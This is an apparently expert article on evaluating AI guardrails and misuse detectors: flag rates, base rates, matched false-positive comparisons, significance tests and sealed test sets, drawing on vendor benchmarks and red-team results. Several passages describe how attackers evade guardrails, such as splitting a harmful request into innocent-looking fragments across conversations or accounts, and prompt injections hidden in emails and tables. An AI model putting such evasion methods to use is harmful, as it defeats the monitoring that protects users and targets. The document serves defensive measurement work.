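| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% flagged | Query | Silent run on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| Kramár and colleagues | 0.7% flagged | Short prompt | Stored benign prompts, partly from real users |

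All three figures concern flags on traffic that is mostly or entirely benign, and none is a detection rate. The first amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

Cunningham and colleagues describe their 0.05% as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38%, but the first figure is the share of queries flagged and the second is the share of conversations. If flags on different queries were independent, a filter that flagged 0.05% of queries would flag about 0.38% of conversations with seven or eight queries each. Their comparison of four systems on production traffic is a better guide to the improvement. The flag rate was 0.073% for their version of the older design and 0.050% for the new one, a reduction of about a third. Two intermediate designs had lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost much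 more to run.

The same paper shows that a false-positive rate from public data may not carry over to a product. The researchers set the thresholds for the older design and the first intermediate one so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the older design flagged 0.073% and the intermediate one flagged 0.038%.

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million queries. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of their flags were correct, and even when the flag rate is very low, almost all the flags can be false alarms. If ten queries in a million were real attempts to get help with such weapons, at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

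Their evidence that the filter stops attacks comes from paid testers instead. In about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious vulnerability, which they defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the new filter is harder to break, though it may well be. It also doesn't give a detection rate, because most of the attempts could have failed for reasons other than the filter, such as a refusal by the model.

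Kramár and colleagues report misses only on stored test sets. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of short attacks written or chosen by security experts, 26.3% of synthetic multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of attacks that a Gemini model had rewritten to disguise them. Its false-positive rate was 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 11.5% on harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The work informed the probes Google has since put into Gemini, but the test results don't show how often those probes catch real attackers.

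At the rates for short prompts, and with one attack in 1,000, about 12% of the probe's flags would be correct. The 0.7% false positive rate could be slightly too high because the benign test set includes samples of user traffic. If a few of those samples were attacks, the probe's correct flags on them would count as false positives.

Several of these systems work in two stages, so a published detection rate may cover the whole system or only the second stage. In Anthropic's silent run, a probe that uses little compute passed 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where the first stage identifies the topic, such as biology, and the second examines only the content selected by the first. If the first stage passes on 95% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A developer who tests the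 second stage only on content that reached it would report 90%. Reading a random sample of the content that the first stage did not pass on would have the same difficulty as any other audit of rare misses.

### Campaigns spread over conversations and accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that, unlike the earlier examples, spanned more than one conversation. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers had divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, but their sustained activity eventually led to detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them.

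A guardrail that judged each request separately might have flagged very few of them, yet the campaign as a whole counts as detected. It could count as one campaign or about 30, because Anthropic uses the word both for the whole operation and for the work against a single target. Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts or the time between the first hostile request and the detection, so an outsider can't calculate a per-account rate or a time to detection. Detection presumably came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into.

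The number of campaigns in the denominator depends on which accounts the operator links. Suppose ten attackers each use five accounts, and the guardrail flags one account per attacker. If the operator links all the accounts correctly, it has detected 10 of 10 campaigns. If it treats every account as a separate attacker, it has detected 10 of 50, or 20%. Linking too many accounts can inflate the rate instead. If the operator merges two attackers because they share a network, a flag on one will count as a detection of both.

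Operators also tend to find linked accounts by starting from one they have already flagged. A campaign with no flagged account never enters the records, so the detection rate calculated from those records would be 100% however many campaigns the guardrail missed. Counts of discovered groups have the same limitation. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists 37 group labels for a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A long list could mean many attackers, good detection, or both.

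An experiment avoids the problem because the researchers know who the attackers are. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that split a harmful question into several innocent-looking ones. They tested whether detectors could distinguish these fragments from fragments of similar questions that models normally answer. Llama Guard 3, judging one prompt at a time, did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised its AUROC to 0.76.

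They then simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious queries and had a model judge them together. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. The history helped the larger model more, but the before figures measure how well a detector ranks prompts, while the after figures measure how well it ranks users.

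Precision held up much better when the detector judged users instead of single prompts. When hostile queries fell from one in 10 to one in 1,000, the precision of the prompt-by-prompt detector at 90% detection fell from 15.6% to 0.3%, while the user-level detector's precision fell only from 18.7% to 13.9%. Part of this advantage is arithmetic, because adding harmless queries to an attacker's history makes hostile prompts rarer without changing the proportion of users who are attackers. Even at 18.7% precision, about four in five flagged users were innocent. The paper also lists false-positive rates of over 80% for the user-level detector, but these equal one minus the precision, so they are the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of benign users flagged.

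The experiment assumes that the provider can trace every query to the right user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use several accounts, although opening them takes money and effort and may look suspicious. They suggest that providers consider stricter identity or payment checks. To measure how well it links accounts, an operator could plant whole campaigns, in which staff pursue one goal from several accounts, and count how many of those accounts its investigators connect.

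## Comparing versions and vendors fairly

Most people look up a detection rate to choose between two products or to decide whether a new version should replace the old one. Published rankings are often a poor guide. GuardionAI, which sells a guardrail called ModernGuard, ranks it first on its own *Prompt Security Leaderboard*. The leaderboard lists eight products but has results for only four, which it ranks by F1. The last column of this table applies the same detection and false-positive rates to traffic in which one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

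| Guardrail | Detection rate | Benign prompts flagged | F1 on the leaderboard | F1 with one attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 86.3% | 1.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 43.0% | 2.2% |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 18.7% | 0.4% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 2.8% |

ModernGuard catches far more attacks than the others, but it flags one benign prompt in six. This barely lowers its F1 score, because the published figures imply that about 58% of the test prompts were attacks. On that mix, a filter that flagged everything would score about 73% and rank second. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the AWS product would move from last place to first by F1.

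ModernGuard might still be the best of the four, but the table doesn't show whether it is. If ModernGuard randomly discarded about six in seven of its flags, it would flag only 2.4% of benign prompts, like Azure's product, but its detection rate would fall to 12.5%, less than half of Azure's. Raising its threshold to reach the same false-positive rate should lose fewer detections, but GuardionAI doesn't report how many fewer. At that rate, ModernGuard could detect anywhere from about 12% to nearly 85% of attacks.

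### Matching false-positive rates

A fair comparison measures detection rates at the same false-positive rate. The tester runs every guardrail on the same benign cases and adjusts the thresholds until each guardrail flags the same share of them, say 1%. The tester then runs the attacks at those thresholds. Ideally, the tester also checks that the false-positive rates still match on a second set of benign cases.

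Matching false-positive rates accurately takes many benign cases. If a guardrail flags 10 of 1,000 benign cases, its true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the true rates of two products that both measure 1% may differ by a factor of two or more. To measure a rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value, the tester needs nearly 10,000 benign cases.

Some products have no threshold to adjust. Azure's, for example, returns only a yes or a no for jailbreaks, according to NeuralTrust, another guardrail vendor. The tester can then adjust the other product's threshold to match Azure's rate.

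NeuralTrust claims to lead the AWS and Azure products "at matched false-positive rates", but the rates in its own tables don't match. In its jailbreak test, NeuralTrust's detector caught 92.0% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.3% of the 10,800 benign prompts, or about 250. The AWS product, at its most sensitive setting, caught 74.1% of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 0.000, which allowing for rounding means it flagged at most five benign prompts.

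For toxic text, comparing the two products at the same false-positive rate would probably reverse the result. When NeuralTrust raised its threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, its false-positive rate fell by 0.9 points, from 2.4% to 1.5%, and its detection rate fell by 3.5 points, from 92.1% to 88.6%. On a curve of the usual shape, each further cut of the same size in false positives lowers detection by at least as much as the last. Cutting the remaining 1.5% to almost nothing would lower NeuralTrust's detection rate by at least another 5 points or so, to about 83% at most, against 88.1% for AWS. By the same reasoning, NeuralTrust's ceiling for jailbreaks is above 80%, so its lead there may be real. NeuralTrust also acknowledges that it has an advantage because it built the benchmark around its own categories of attack.

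When detection is counted by conversation, the tester has to compare guardrails at the same share of benign conversations flagged, not the same share of benign turns. Suppose two guardrails each flag 0.5% of benign turns, and every conversation has 20 turns. The first guardrail's flags are independent, so it flags 9.5% of benign conversations. The second guardrail's flags cluster, with an average of four in each flagged conversation, so it flags only 2.5%. To match that, the first guardrail would have to flag only about 0.13% of benign turns, which would lower its detection rate.

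A single matched rate may not be enough, because the curves of two guardrails can cross, as in this invented example.

| Benign conversations flagged | Attacks caught by guardrail C | Attacks caught by guardrail D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 35% |
| 1% | 72% | 72% |
| 5% | 78% | 92% |

An operator whose staff can handle 1,000 false alarms per million conversations should choose C. One that only logs flags for later analysis might prefer D. A vendor that chooses the false-alarm rate after seeing the curves can make either product look better, so the tester should fix the rate in advance or publish results at several rates.

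Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* shows how much the operating point can matter. The email-security company tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails. On a composite of three scores, larger models generally did better. When Abnormal required 99% of a model's flags to be correct, most of the models, including every open model the company had hosted itself, caught only a small fraction of the attacks. Models matched on precision can still have different false-positive rates. At 99% precision, a model is allowed one false alarm for every 99 attacks it catches, so a model that catches more attacks may also raise more false alarms.

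### Gate AI's protocol

In *Gate AI* (2026), Goehausen and Sousa used a more careful protocol to test their own company's detector, Gate. They criticised vendors for choosing a different threshold for each dataset and not disclosing it. They pooled 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, split them randomly into five parts, and scored each part with a model trained on the other four. They chose the single threshold that gave the highest F1 while flagging at most 1% of benign prompts, and used it for every dataset. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks and flagged 1.0% of benign prompts. At a threshold chosen for F1 alone, it caught 98.9% of attacks and flagged 4.2% of benign prompts.

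This is much more informative than a ranking by F1. Goehausen and Sousa also report the F1 of a filter that flags everything, which is 84.4% because nearly three quarters of the prompts are attacks. Gate's F1 of 97.4% is therefore less remarkable than it looks, though its low false-positive rate supports the result.

They compared Gate with rivals using scores that the rivals or other researchers had published. Where a rival's false-positive rate on a dataset was available, they set Gate's threshold to give the same rate on that dataset. They admit that this slightly overstates Gate's score, because they chose the threshold using the same prompts they then scored.

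The effect may be substantial on a small dataset. BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in external text, supplied only 125 prompts. Gate's F1 on BIPIA was 80.2% at the global threshold, below the 88.0% that the makers of JavelinGuard, a rival, reported for it. When Goehausen and Sousa adjusted Gate's threshold to match JavelinGuard's false-positive rate of 0.0%, Gate's F1 rose to 91.9%, higher than JavelinGuard's. If neither threshold flagged any benign prompts, Gate's detection rate must have risen from about 67% to 85%. But a threshold chosen this way will flag some new benign prompts, about 1.6% on average if 60 of the 125 prompts were benign.

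The results table also favours Gate because it shows a matched comparison only where moving the threshold improves Gate's score. Three of the 16 datasets have such a line, and readers can't see the comparisons in which matching would have lowered Gate's score. A separate column for one competitor, Lakera Guard, doesn't have this filter. On the deepset dataset, for example, matching lowers Gate's F1 from 90.8% to 88.7%, still ahead of Lakera's 82.3%. But only two of the seven comparisons in that column are true matches. For the other five, Lakera's false-positive rate was missing or was itself the metric being compared.

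Gate's greatest advantage is probably that it is trained on about four fifths of each dataset before it scores the rest, while a rival may not have been trained on that dataset at all. Fomin's experiments suggest that this advantage can add as much as 25 points of accuracy. Goehausen and Sousa also tested Gate with each dataset left out of training, but they didn't base the rankings on those tests.

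The protocol covers single prompts and leaves out attackers who adapt. The product customers use was also trained further on internal data, so its rates may differ from the published ones. Gate's results are decent evidence of how well one detector handles familiar kinds of attack at a stated false-positive rate, but much weaker evidence that it beats its rivals.

### Comparisons by Red Hat and Mozilla.ai

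Sometimes no matching is necessary. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI systems, used a roughly balanced mix of attacks and benign prompts to compare two guardrail configurations from its own tutorials. One searched for text patterns, and the other used a small language model, DeBERTa.

| Configuration | Detection rate | Benign prompts flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 16.5% | 3.3% | 14 ms |
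| DeBERTa | 82.3% | 2.3% | 45 ms |

DeBERTa caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms, so it did better on this test whatever the operator's tolerance for false alarms. It is slower, and because the test prompts are public, it may have trained on some of them. Red Hat wants readers to use its tools but had little reason to favour one configuration over the other. Red Hat has more at stake in the later *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which compares its guardrails with Jev models.

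Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested ten detectors on attacks hidden in emails and in tables, together with about 11,250 benign prompts. It concluded that only PIGuard did well on both kinds of attack. Mozilla.ai makes any-guardrail, a tool that runs many open guardrails through one interface, so it has an interest in people comparing guardrails but no obvious stake in which one wins.

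Mozilla.ai published precision and detection rates but no false-positive rates. Readers can work those out, at least roughly, from the published rates and the number of prompts in each set.

| Detector | Attacks caught in emails | Attacks caught in tables | Benign prompts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |
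| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |

The winner flagged about a quarter of benign prompts, which few operators could accept. On emails, Sentinel had a slightly higher F1 than PIGuard (0.87 against 0.86), and its false-positive rate was about a quarter of PIGuard's. On tables, Sentinel's F1 fell to 0.03. A buyer whose AI agent reads both emails and tables would still have reason to prefer PIGuard, but only after finding out what share of attacks it detects at a tolerable false-positive rate.

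The benign prompts came from a separate collection of requests to chatbots, not from harmless emails and tables. The 26% therefore doesn't show how often PIGuard would flag ordinary email. A detector could also do well in this test by recognising the format of the text instead of the attack.

People who repeat a ranking tend to leave out these details. WashU's *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* (2026), an announcement from the university where researchers developed PIGuard, reports that PIGuard ranked first among all the models tested but does not mention false positives.

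### Is the difference larger than chance?

Even at matched false-positive rates, a small difference in detection may be due to chance. If two versions face the same attacks, the tester should compare them attack by attack. Suppose version 1 catches 150 of 200 campaigns and version 2 catches 160, a gain of 5 percentage points. Both catch 142 campaigns and both miss 32. Version 2 alone catches 18, and version 1 alone catches 8.

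The comparison depends only on the 26 campaigns where the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any of these campaigns, like 26 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, would then be about 0.08. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Many researchers would not consider a gain established at a *p*-value of 0.08, though it is some evidence that version 2 is better.

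Treating the paired results as two separate samples would give a *p*-value of about 0.23, because most of the variation between campaigns affects both versions alike. A common approximation to McNemar's test gives a *p*-value just under 0.05 for the same counts, so the tester should specify the test before seeing the results. With the same proportions, about 400 campaigns would give roughly an 80% chance of a *p*-value below 0.05.

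Pairing requires both products' results on every attack. Goehausen and Sousa took their rivals' scores from published work instead of rerunning the products, so they couldn't use a paired test. They calculated intervals for Gate's scores and describe a comparison as within noise when the rival's score falls inside Gate's interval.

Some vendors release a new version only if it beats the old one, as NeuralTrust does on its own benchmark. By itself, this is a weak safeguard. If two versions are equally good but give different results on 26 campaigns, the new one will come out ahead about 42% of the time. A vendor that keeps trying new versions will soon find one that passes, and the selection effect described earlier will inflate that version's score.

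### Resampling campaigns

A confidence interval for a detection rate should treat the campaign as the sampling unit, even when the rate counts turns. The bootstrap is a convenient way to calculate one. From 200 campaigns, the tester draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each campaign drawn, the tester includes all its turns and the results of both versions. The tester then calculates the difference in detection rate between the versions, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

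Drawing individual turns instead makes the interval too narrow, because turns from the same campaign tend to get the same result. If every campaign has *m* hostile turns, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two turns in the same campaign, the standard error of the per-turn rate is larger than for independent turns by a factor of:

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a guardrail catches half of 2,000 hostile turns, ten from each of 200 campaigns. If the turns were independent, the margin of error would be 2.2 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between turns in the same campaign, it would be 5.1 points, and if all the turns in a campaign had the same result, it would be 6.9.

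The unit may have to be larger than a campaign. If one person wrote 20 of the campaigns from a single template, the tester should draw all 20 together. Goehausen and Sousa draw individual prompts within each of their 16 datasets, so their intervals apply only to other prompts from those datasets. To estimate how Gate would do on new datasets, they would have to draw whole datasets, and the interval would be much wider because there are only 16.

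### What a perfect score proves

Vendors sometimes report that their product stopped every attack in a test. Suppose a guardrail has no failures in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

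The bound is about 0.4% if we count the 720 runs as trials, and about 4% if we count the 72 scenarios. The larger figure is usually safer because ten runs of the same scenario are far from independent. If a guardrail always gives the same score to the same text, it would return the same result all ten times, and the extra runs would add no information.

Repeating a scenario is still useful when the attacked model or the guardrail behaves randomly, since a single run could miss an occasional failure. But ten runs without a failure only show that the scenario's failure rate is probably below 26%.

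Neither bound covers attacks outside the set. The calculation assumes that the tester drew the scenarios at random from all the attacks of interest, but testers usually write them or choose them by hand. If all 72 scenarios are in English, a perfect score gives no bound for attacks in Turkish.

### Three sets of attacks

No single set of attacks can both help developers fix a guardrail and measure it fairly. A sensible procedure uses three.

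The first is an open regression set, which contains every attack the guardrail has missed and a broad selection of older ones. Developers run it on each new version and read the results case by case. In the example above, they would look first at the 8 campaigns that version 1 caught and version 2 missed. Because they tune the guardrail on this set, its score shouldn't appear in a sales brochure.

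An open set also biases comparisons between versions. If the set contains only 100 attacks that version 1 missed, version 1 scores zero, and version 2 will look better even if it misses just as many attacks elsewhere. Vendor comparisons have the same problem when a tester collects attacks that got past one product and uses them to compare it with another.

The second is a sealed set, which developers never see and testers use only for major decisions, such as whether to release a version. Someone outside the development team should hold it and return only total scores. For a paired test, the holder can also release the two counts of disagreements, 18 and 8 in the example, without identifying the campaigns. The holder should log every use and replace the set after a fixed number of uses.

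The third is a live round with adaptive attackers, who have the same budget and get the same kind of feedback for every product.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Zuplo's *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic in which prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If 100 independent attempts each had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time, so the larger number of attempts could account for the whole rise. If a vendor compared its own single-attempt rate with a rival's 100-attempt rate, its product could seem 50 times as strong even if the two were equally strong.

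Attackers also use what they learn from one product against the next. The tester can have half of them start with product A and half with product B, and give each attacker different goals for the two products. The attacker is then the natural unit for the statistics. With 20 attackers, at least 15 would have to do better against the same product for the *p*-value to fall below 0.05.

### Keeping the conditions equal

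In a replay, every guardrail should receive the same conversation history, including the model's replies. If one product receives only the latest message and another receives the whole conversation, the test compares how the products were installed as well as the products themselves. Some guardrails can't process long histories, so the tester should report where the text was cut. In a live round, the histories diverge, so the tester can only keep the starting point, the protected model and the budget the same.

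Cloud products can change without notice, so the tester should record the version, the date and every setting. If a product has no version number, the tester can run a small fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the test. A change in the scores would show that the product had changed. Alternating between products also helps, instead of testing one in March and the other in June.

Vendors should declare which public collections they used for training. The tester can then report results on those collections separately, or exclude them for every product. A declaration is hard to verify, but it is better than leaving readers to guess, and a vendor risks its reputation by making a false one.

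Vendors also cover different attacks. NSS Labs, a testing company, matches its tests to each product's documented features. This avoids penalising a product for missing attacks its maker never claimed to catch, but it means that products' detection rates are based on different sets of attacks. Suppose one product covers only prompt injection and catches 95% of 500 attacks, while another covers more and catches 85% of 1,000 attacks that include those 500. The second product may still have caught 96% of the injections. A fair comparison would use the attacks that both products claim to catch, then report separately how much each one covers.

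### Lessons from security testing

F5, which sells AI security products, conceded in *Setting the standard* (2026) that no broadly accepted, rigorous standards exist for testing whether such products work. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an NSS Labs white paper on the subject. Vendors are therefore helping to shape the tests that will be used to judge their products. Their knowledge is useful, but their involvement is a good reason to publish the rules before any results.

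Makers of antivirus software had similar disputes, and the industry has a testing standards body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) covers how testers and vendors should behave. According to an earlier draft, *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2017), the standard specifies what information the two sides must exchange and how. A test can comply with the standard and still use poorly chosen attacks.

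SecureIQLab, a testing company, has already applied a later version of the standard to guardrails. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out 24 attack scenarios and 8 that check for false positives, such as a training document that discusses jailbreaks. SecureIQLab gives each vendor an isolated test environment, so one product can't learn from attacks on another, and runs every test case several times. Vendors can review their results and dispute them with evidence, and any change to the scoring applies to all vendors. AMTSO's public record of the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), dates the notice to 23 March 2026 and the start of testing to 4 April. Publishing the plan before testing makes it harder to change the rules once results come in.

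SecureIQLab tests each product with the vendor's default settings. Many customers use the products this way, but each product then runs at a different false-positive rate. A fuller test would report results both at the defaults and at a matched false-positive rate.

The scoring also combines blocking and logging, which a buyer may want to keep apart. A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without logging, and 25% for one that it logs but lets through. A product that logs every attack and blocks none therefore scores 25%, the same as one that blocks a third of attacks and logs nothing. A buyer who needs attacks stopped would want to see separate counts of blocked and logged attacks.

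AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2018) is a useful precedent for live tests. It covers tests that run malware on a machine instead of only scanning files, and gives guidance on reproducibility, logging and how to measure success. AMTSO considers these tests more realistic than static ones but harder to run. Live tests of guardrails face the same trade-off, so a tester should keep a full log of every attempt even though nobody can repeat the test exactly.

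MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, which test products that detect computer intrusions. Its staff re-enact the known methods of a real hacking group, step by step, against every product. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step and doesn't declare a winner. A guardrail tester could likewise publish results turn by turn, so that readers could apply their own rule for when a campaign counts as detected and their own deadline for detecting it.

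### Can anyone check a sealed set?

The main objection to sealed sets is that outsiders can't check them for faults, as they can with open sets. The labels may be wrong, the attacks may be unrealistic, or the holder may have chosen attacks that suit a particular product. This objection is strong when a vendor tests its own product on a set it sealed, because readers then have to trust the party with the most to gain.

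It is weaker when the holder is independent and lets vendors examine the results. *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, from the antivirus testing company AV-Comparatives, describes one such review. Of the 21 vendors in the test, 9 gave feedback, and they disputed 38 samples. AV-Comparatives accepted 25 of the disputes, and none of them affected the rankings. This is reassuring about that test, but vendors have little reason to dispute a sample that helps them. If a product flags a harmless file that the tester wrongly labelled as malware, its maker keeps the point by staying silent. The tester should therefore also check a random sample of undisputed labels.

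Another option is to publish the cases and keep only the labels secret. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this, in which AI models judge whether code samples are vulnerable. AWS released all 14,822 samples without labels, mixing 5,127 unscored samples with 9,695 scored ones. Users submit predictions and AWS scores them. Outsiders can judge whether the samples are realistic, and developers can't easily tune a model to the answers. Developers could still label the samples themselves, but labeling so many would be expensive.

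AWS had people check 100 random labels, and they found no errors. By the formula for perfect scores, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which matters when two products differ by only a few points. AWS also made samples harder whenever leading models classified them correctly, so the benchmark may be unfair to those models compared with equally good ones that AWS didn't use to test samples.

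A holder can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed set before the test, then release the set once it is retired. Anyone can then check the labels and confirm that the holder didn't change the set after seeing the results, though by then buyers will have acted on the scores. A sealed set with these safeguards is better evidence than an open one that developers have tuned on for months, but a buyer may learn more from an open set with known faults than from a sealed set without the safeguards.

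### A reporting checklist

A report that compares guardrails should give:

- **The products:** the version, date, settings and threshold of each one, and whether the tester used the defaults.
- **The interests involved:** who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether any of them sells one of the products.
- **The unit:** turn, conversation or campaign, with the rule and deadline for counting a campaign as detected.
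- **The counts:** attacks caught and missed, and benign cases flagged and passed, for each source of data as well as in total.
- **The false-positive rate:** measured in the same unit as detection, with detection rates at two or more matched rates.
- **The conversations:** their lengths, the number of hostile turns, and exactly how much of the history each product received.
- **The origin of the attacks:** who wrote them, which products had trained on them, and how often anyone had used the set before.
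- **The response to a flag:** whether it blocks the turn, ends access or only creates a log entry, and how often attacks succeed with and without the guardrail.
- **The time to detection:** its starting point, and the share of all campaigns flagged by each deadline, with missed campaigns included.
- **The live attackers:** how many there were, what they knew, what feedback they got, and their success rates at several budgets.
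- **The uncertainty:** the number of attacks that only one product caught, the test used, and the unit that the tester resampled.
- **The labels:** who assigned them, how many a second person checked, and what happened to disputed cases.
- **The gaps:** the languages, attack types and kinds of ordinary use that the test left out.
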